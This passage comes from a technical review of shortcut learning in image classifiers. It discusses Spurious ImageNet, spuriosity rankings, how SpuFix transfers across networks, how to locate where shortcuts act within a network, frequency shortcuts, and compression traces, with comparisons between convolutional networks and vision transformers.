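In 34 of the 93 classes with a shortcut, noise on some shortcut caused a drop at least 20 points larger than noise on some object feature. This criterion is easy to meet because it can compare the most important shortcut with the least important object feature, so it doesn't show that shortcuts mattered more overall in these classes. Larger masks also add more noise, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the average amount of noise similar.

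They then merged each image's shortcut masks into one mask and its object masks into another, and tested four ordinary convolutional networks (ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7). In all four, adding noise to the shortcuts lowered accuracy about as much as adding noise to the object features, at every noise level.

Noise affected the classes very differently. Without noise, accuracy was 100% for both triumphal arches and ostriches. With very strong noise on the shortcuts (σ = 2), it fell to about 40% for the arches and almost 0% for the ostriches. But the masks have soft edges, so at this strength even a mask value of 0.2 on the bird itself would add a lot of noise to it, which makes the results for weak noise more informative.

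Neuhaus and colleagues object that these tests do not show whether a shortcut is harmful, meaning that it can trigger the prediction when the object is absent. A network could recognise drakes less accurately when noise covers the water, yet never label a lake without ducks as a drake. They add that the tests need accurate masks, and that blacking out only the object leaves its outline visible.

### Photographs that show only the shortcut

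Spurious ImageNet, a collection of 75 photographs for each of 100 shortcuts, tests directly for harm. Candidate photographs were sorted by the contribution of the shortcut's component, and only those that at least two of four networks assigned to the class were considered. Two people then had to agree that a photograph showed the shortcut but not the object.

They scored each network with the same AUC used to test SpuFix. The AUC is 1 if the network is always more confident in the class for images of the object than for images with only the shortcut. The table gives the average AUC over all 100 classes for three networks trained on different data.

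| Network | Type | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | convolutional | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.893 |
| ViT-B | transformer | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Training a network to recognise feeders as a separate class encourages it to distinguish them from hummingbirds. Fine-tuning on the usual 1,000 classes removed part of this benefit in all three networks, but it raised the AUC of Swin-B, another transformer, from 0.808 to 0.877. Pre-training on other large collections gave similar results, with a CLIP vision transformer reaching an AUC of 0.912.

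Neuhaus and colleagues see no clear trend by architecture. Among the networks trained only on ordinary ImageNet, transformers had a small advantage. All five scored at least 0.850, compared with only three of the 18 non-robust convolutional networks. However, the four networks used to help select the photographs were all convolutional, so the test is biased towards pictures on which such networks fail. Among the networks trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned, convolutional networks scored between 0.887 and 0.919 and transformers between 0.845 and 0.921.

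A network can have a high AUC and still rely on the shortcut. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" because it gave real quills even higher scores than handwriting, but it still classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills, although none showed one. For "puck", it assigned every photograph to the class, although none contained a puck.

### Accuracy with and without the shortcut

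Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, compared networks on ordinary validation images, which all belong to the class but show its shortcuts to different degrees. They used the 630 shortcuts in Salient ImageNet and gave each image a score:

spuriosity = average of (v_j − μ_j) / s_j over the shortcut dimensions of the class

Here v_j is the activation of dimension j in the robust network, and μ_j and s_j are its mean and standard deviation over the class. If a class has two shortcut dimensions and an image is 2 standard deviations above the mean on one and 0.5 on the other, its spuriosity is 1.25. The spurious gap is the accuracy on a class's ten highest-spuriosity images minus the accuracy on its ten lowest.

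All 89 networks tested were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on images without the shortcuts than on images with them. Networks trained like CLIP did better on images without the shortcuts than their accuracy on the other images would predict, and adversarially robust networks did worse. Robust networks may therefore rely on these shortcuts more than ordinary networks do, so searching with a robust network could make a shortcut look more important than it is in the network someone wants to correct.

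The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between networks. The gaps in each class were also similar across networks, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data influence shortcuts much more than the training method does.

This conclusion is plausible, but the networks may agree partly because they were all tested on the same 20 images per class. For example, water is a shortcut for "otter". If the ten photographs without water happened to show small or partly hidden otters, every network would do worse on them, whether or not it used the water.

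A further experiment makes it less likely that the low-spuriosity images are merely difficult. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues refitted the last layer of five networks, including ResNets and vision transformers, on the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each class. The gap fell below 5 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1–3 points. Refitting on random images or on images the network had misclassified did not close the gap. If difficulty were the explanation, the misclassified images should have helped too. The experiment also shows that a ranking from one network can help to correct another without anyone finding the matching dimensions.

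In 15.7% of the classes, networks were less accurate when the shortcut was present. For "car wheel", for example, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on images with a clearly visible car body. The car body is a shortcut for "car wheel" but an object feature for several kinds of car, and 63.8% of the shortcuts are object features for some other class. In the five classes where accuracy dropped most, 80% of the images with the highest spuriosity contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those with the lowest. Many of the answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable.

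### Finding the matching direction in another network

Relying on the same shortcut does not require two networks to represent it in the same way. Dimension 925 of one network has no connection with dimension 925 of another, and the embeddings may not even have the same length. To use SpuFix on other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look for the direction whose values rise and fall with the original component's contribution:

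1. Run the training images of the class through both networks.
2. For each image, record the original component's contribution α and the new network's list of class contributions, minus the class average. Call this centred list z̃.
3. Find the direction b of length 1 that has the greatest covariance with α.

The solution is a weighted sum of the images' lists, scaled to length 1:

b = Σ α z̃ / ‖Σ α z̃‖

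Suppose the class has three images, and the original component contributes 1, −1 and 0 points to their class scores. In the new network, their centred lists are (2, 1), (−1, −3) and (−1, 2). The weighted sum is (2, 1) − (−1, −3) = (3, 4), so b is (0.6, 0.8). The first image's coordinate along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The entries of b add up to 1.4, so this direction adds 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 points to the image's class score, and SpuFix subtracts them.

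If a class has several shortcuts, their directions in the new network may not be at right angles, so Neuhaus and colleagues calculate all the coordinates together to avoid subtracting the same contribution twice. The method gives back the original components when it is applied to the original network.

The table shows the average AUC on Spurious ImageNet before and after the correction. The last column gives the improvement as a share of the distance to a perfect score of 1.

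| Network | Before | After | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (original) | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50 | 0.651 | 0.764 | 32% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.850 | 0.859 | 6% |
| VOLO-D5 (transformer) | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
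| BEiT-L (transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k) | 0.921 | 0.927 | 8% |

The correction helped nearly every network, and accuracy on ordinary test images changed by at most 0.1 points except in some versions of ResNet-50. But only the other robust network improved about as much as the original network. An ordinary ResNet-50, which has the same architecture as the original, benefited no more than ViT-B did. How well the correction transfers therefore seems to depend more on how a network was trained than on whether it is a transformer. In ViT-B, the improvement was concentrated in a few classes, with the AUC rising by more than 0.05 for "flagpole", "pole", "puck", "bookshop" and "lighter".

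The formula produces a direction even for a network that doesn't encode the shortcut, so only the improved AUC is evidence of a match. The direction can also include anything that varies with the shortcut. If hummingbirds at feeders usually hover, for example, b may contain information about hovering birds, and subtracting b would remove some legitimate evidence. The small gains could be due to this kind of poor match, or to the new network encoding the shortcut in several directions.

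### Where the selection methods have been tested

Transferring a known shortcut is easier than selecting shortcuts from scratch in each network. The table lists the image networks and datasets on which researchers tested the main selection methods.

| Method | Networks | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Waterbirds, CelebA, UTKFace |
| Class-wise principal components | two robust ResNet-50s | ImageNet |
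| NeuronTune | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | Waterbirds, CelebA, nine broad ImageNet classes |
| BEE | CLIP, with checks on other networks | Waterbirds, CelebA, ImageNet |
| Bird score minus background score | ResNet-50, RegNetY, DINOv2 | Waterbirds |
| Muting correlated SAE units | ResNet-50, AlexNet | Waterbirds, ISIC |
| SAE units more active with the shortcut | CLIP | Waterbirds, CelebA, ImageNet with added words |
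| Residual replacement model | vision transformer | seven ImageNet classes |

ShortcutProbe and NSF also used Waterbirds and CelebA, and ShortcutProbe added chest X-rays. Most of the evidence comes from ResNets and from Waterbirds and CelebA, where the researchers knew the shortcut in advance.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues extended the average-contribution method to Waterbirds and the face datasets. They kept the embedding of a robust ImageNet network and fitted only a new last layer, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, they found dimensions that responded entirely to the background. When they classified blond and brown hair in CelebA, some dimensions responded to faces, and the most and least activating images showed people of different races. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the shortcuts included suits and ties for "male" and the colour pink for "female". The search can therefore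 work on data the embedding was not trained on, but these are selected examples and don't show how many shortcuts the search misses.

Only the bird score has been compared directly on convolutional networks and a transformer. It helped with ResNet-50 and RegNetY but not with DINOv2, whose individual embedding dimensions hardly separated bird from background. NeuronTune's score uses the absolute values of activations. This makes no difference in a ResNet but could be a further problem in vision transformers, whose embeddings can usually contain negative activations. The score would treat a strongly negative activation like a strongly positive one, even if the two have different meanings.

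*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a "neuron spurious score" for measuring how much a neuron depends on shortcuts, and applies it to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The motivation was that existing corrections work in some cases and fail in others.

### Where in the network a shortcut does its damage

One reason for such failures may be that shortcuts affect different layers in different networks. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by training some layers on data with a shortcut and the others on data without it.

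The experiments used three datasets. In CIFAR-10, the shortcut was a handwritten digit printed over the corner of each picture, either strongly or faintly, and the CIFAR-10 results below are for the strong version. In Waterbirds the shortcut was the background, and in CelebA it was gender. In the clean version of each dataset, the shortcut was unrelated to the class. For the skewed version, 127 of every 128 pictures, or 15 of every 16, were replaced with ones in which the shortcut matched the class.

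Each network was divided into six blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer. Two copies of the network trained side by side, one on the clean version of the pictures and the other on the skewed version of the same pictures. The copies shared some blocks, which learned from only one version, while the remaining blocks learned separately in each copy. This gave every block the same amount of training and let it adapt gradually to its neighbours, so any difference in error came from the data.

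Suppose a network makes 2% errors on clean test pictures after clean training and 20% after skewed training. The skew has added 18 points. Tsoy and Konstantinov divide this damage in two ways:

- *Encoding* measures how much the early blocks lead later ones to use the shortcut. If the first three blocks learn from clean data and the rest from skewed data, and the error is 8%, clean early blocks have prevented 12 of the 18 points. The first three blocks account for 67% of the encoding.
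- *Forgetting* measures how much object information the early blocks have lost. If the first three blocks learn from skewed data and the rest from clean data, and the error is 5%, the later blocks could not repair 3 of the 18 points. The first three blocks account for 17% of the forgetting.

No single block accounted for all the damage. The next table shows how much of the encoding happened in the first three blocks, for networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained with the more frequent shortcut.

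| Network | CIFAR-10 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% |

The networks encoded the printed digit earliest and gender, a more abstract property, latest. DeiT-Ti encoded shortcuts earlier than the three convolutional networks, although the difference was small on CelebA. The blocks do not correspond exactly between architectures, so the order is more reliable than the percentages.

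Forgetting followed a much more regular pattern. The last layer accounted for 67–88% of it in all twelve combinations of network and dataset, meaning that training only that layer on clean data prevented most of the damage, even though the rest of the network had learned from skewed data. "Forgetting" is a misleading name for this share, because the embedding still contained the object information but the last layer did not use it. This agrees with the success of last-layer retraining.

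In the reverse experiment, the first five blocks were trained on clean data and the last layer on skewed data. The last layer caused less than 1% of the damage on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, and up to 17.5% on CelebA. It therefore relied on a shortcut mainly when the shortcut had also influenced the embedding.

Tsoy and Konstantinov argue that corrections aimed at particular layers should be specific to the dataset and architecture. These two factors explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding took place. The optimiser and the frequency of the shortcut mattered more for forgetting. The measurements helped to predict whether changing a block's learning rate or freezing blocks would reduce the damage, but not the effect of changing the weight decay.

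Their argument is convincing for corrections that change early or middle layers. It applies less to the choice of dimensions in the embedding, because the experiments trained whole blocks. The consistent result for the last layer suggests that one general repair is possible with clean data, but the selection methods are meant for cases where no clean data is available.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

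Direct comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers have given conflicting results. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, tested both on three benchmarks and found transformers more robust than convolutional networks when pre-trained on a large enough dataset.

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, came closer to the opposite result. They added artificial shortcuts whose position and brightness depended on the class, then tested the trained networks with and without the shortcuts. Convolutional networks were less likely to rely entirely on the shortcut when trained with lower learning rates. Vision transformers made almost no use of the picture's real content, especially those without positional encodings, which mark each patch's position in the image.

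Tsoy and Konstantinov's error rates suggest that the division into convolutional networks and transformers is too coarse. On Waterbirds, the more frequent shortcut added 10 points to the error of ConvNeXt-T, 16 to ResNet-18's, 18 to DeiT-Ti's and 23 to VGG-11's. The smallest and largest increases were both in convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-T is also much larger than DeiT-Ti, so size could account for part of the difference between them. On CelebA, the error of all four networks rose by 13 to 16 points.

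Training methods can matter even when the architecture stays the same. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, compared three versions of ViT-B/16. One learned from class labels throughout. The other two had first learned without labels, using the methods DINO and MAE. (MAE, for example, learns to fill in missing parts of pictures.)

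A token is the list of numbers that a vision transformer keeps for each patch of a picture, of which there are 196 in this case. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer can process a picture with a token missing. Kang and colleagues removed one token at a time and recorded how much the confidence in the correct class fell. They then compared tokens inside and outside the box that marks the object:

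maximum index = largest fall outside the box / largest fall inside the box

If the most important background patch lowers the confidence by 0.06 and the most important object patch lowers it by 0.12, the index is 0.5. A value above 1 means that the most important patch lies outside the box. A second index uses averages instead of maximums.

| Images and index | Class labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
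| Correct in all three networks, maximum | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Correct in all three networks, average | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Wrong in at least one network, maximum | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Wrong in at least one network, average | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The DINO network depended less on the surroundings than the MAE and supervised networks did, on images that all three classified correctly. MAE also learns without labels but did no better than supervised training, so the absence of labels alone doesn't explain DINO's result.

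The worst classes were again similar across networks. Among correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest values of the maximum index in every version. The first two are also among the 15 classes for which Salient ImageNet found only shortcuts.

The boxes cause some of the high values. In one image of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as background. Ping-pong balls can be smaller than a single patch. The method can also miss shortcuts, because a lake covers many patches and a network that relies on water may hardly react to the loss of one. The method is better at detecting small cues, such as the watermarks that Kang and colleagues found in several images.

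### Frequency shortcuts

Some regularities are hard to find by looking at pictures. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns with different directions and spacings, called frequencies. Coarse waves describe large areas of light and dark, while fine ones describe textures and edges. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class:

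1. Divide the full range of frequencies into large patches and draw many random selections, each containing 60% of the patches.
2. Remove all other frequencies from a set of training images, and measure the network's error for each class.
3. Keep the selections with the lowest error for each class, divide them into smaller patches, and repeat.

After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). A class counts as having a frequency shortcut if the network still recognises more than a chosen share of its images from these frequencies alone.

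Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio found such classes in ResNet-18, ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-B, and CCT, which combines convolution with a transformer. With a threshold of 90%, the only such class for ResNet-18 was "window screen". The network recognised 94% of the filtered images in that class but only 66% of the complete ones.

This surprising difference has two possible explanations. Other content in the complete pictures may interfere with the network's recognition of the screen's texture. Or filtering may make almost any picture look like a mesh, in which case the network would also classify filtered pictures of other things as "window screen". The share of correctly recognised screens cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it does not count false alarms.

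Unlike lakes and feeders, a frequency shortcut can be part of the object itself. Mesh is what makes something a window screen, and stripes are part of a zebra. These patterns are shortcuts only in the sense that they are simple and may make the network less likely to learn anything else about the class.

Whether frequency shortcuts harm accuracy depends on the test images. Classes with these shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on new photographs and on blurred or noisy ones, which largely preserve texture. They had lower accuracy on paintings, cartoons and toys, where the texture is missing or different. CCT had the strongest tendency towards frequency shortcuts but also did well on the new, blurred and noisy photographs, so using a simple texture did not prevent it from learning other features.

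### Traces of cameras and compression

Cameras and image compression leave almost invisible traces that can be associated with a class, just as water is with waterbirds. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found such associations in two large training collections. In ImageNet, JPEG compression settings are weakly related to the class. In LAION, a collection of captioned pictures, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

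To test whether networks learn these associations, Stojnić and colleagues created stronger ones. They defined 22 combinations of compression settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They compressed each training image using its class's settings with probability p, and random settings otherwise. ResNet-50s trained with a higher p encoded the compression settings more clearly. These networks also encoded resizing and camera make more clearly, although the experiment had not linked either to the classes.

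Stojnić and colleagues also measured whether the traces affected recognition. They classified each test image by the most similar training images in the embedding. In one condition, training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had different compression. In the other condition, this was reversed. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions shows how much compression interferes with recognition. This difference grew with p, so the networks' embeddings encoded the traces strongly enough to affect classification. With strong associations, accuracy on unaltered test images fell as well.

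In Neuhaus and colleagues' test, training on ImageNet-21k made networks less dependent on visible shortcuts such as feeders and flags. But its classes are more closely associated with compression settings than those of ordinary ImageNet, and networks trained on it were more sensitive to invisible shortcuts such as compression and camera traces. This held for both convolutional networks and transformers. Networks trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, were among the most sensitive, while the DINO family, which learns without labels, was less sensitive.

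Stojnić and colleagues corrected embeddings without identifying individual dimensions. They added a linear layer after the finished embedding and trained it to hide the compression settings from a classifier while keeping its output close to the original embedding. The layer also made the embeddings less sensitive to other image processing and to the camera used, and recognition stayed the same or improved slightly. On drawings, corrupted photographs and other unusual images, many networks improved, but some that were already less sensitive, such as DINOv2, got worse.

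Blurring, greyscale conversion and random colour changes during training also reduced the sensitivity. With all three, a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Training on greyscale pictures could help with sketches even if compression played no part, so this gain is weak evidence that compression traces had caused the errors.

Compression traces would be very hard to find with the visualisations used for Salient ImageNet. The traces can cover the whole picture, so a heatmap would not single out an object, and the most activating photographs might have nothing visible in common. Generated pictures may not avoid this problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks only on images from Stable Diffusion, all compressed in the same way, and these networks still encoded compression and resizing about as well as networks trained on real photographs. The generator had apparently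 learned to imitate the traces along with the objects. So when a generated picture of a feeder activates a dimension, part of the response could come from these traces. Testing an unrelated picture from the same generator would help to reveal this.
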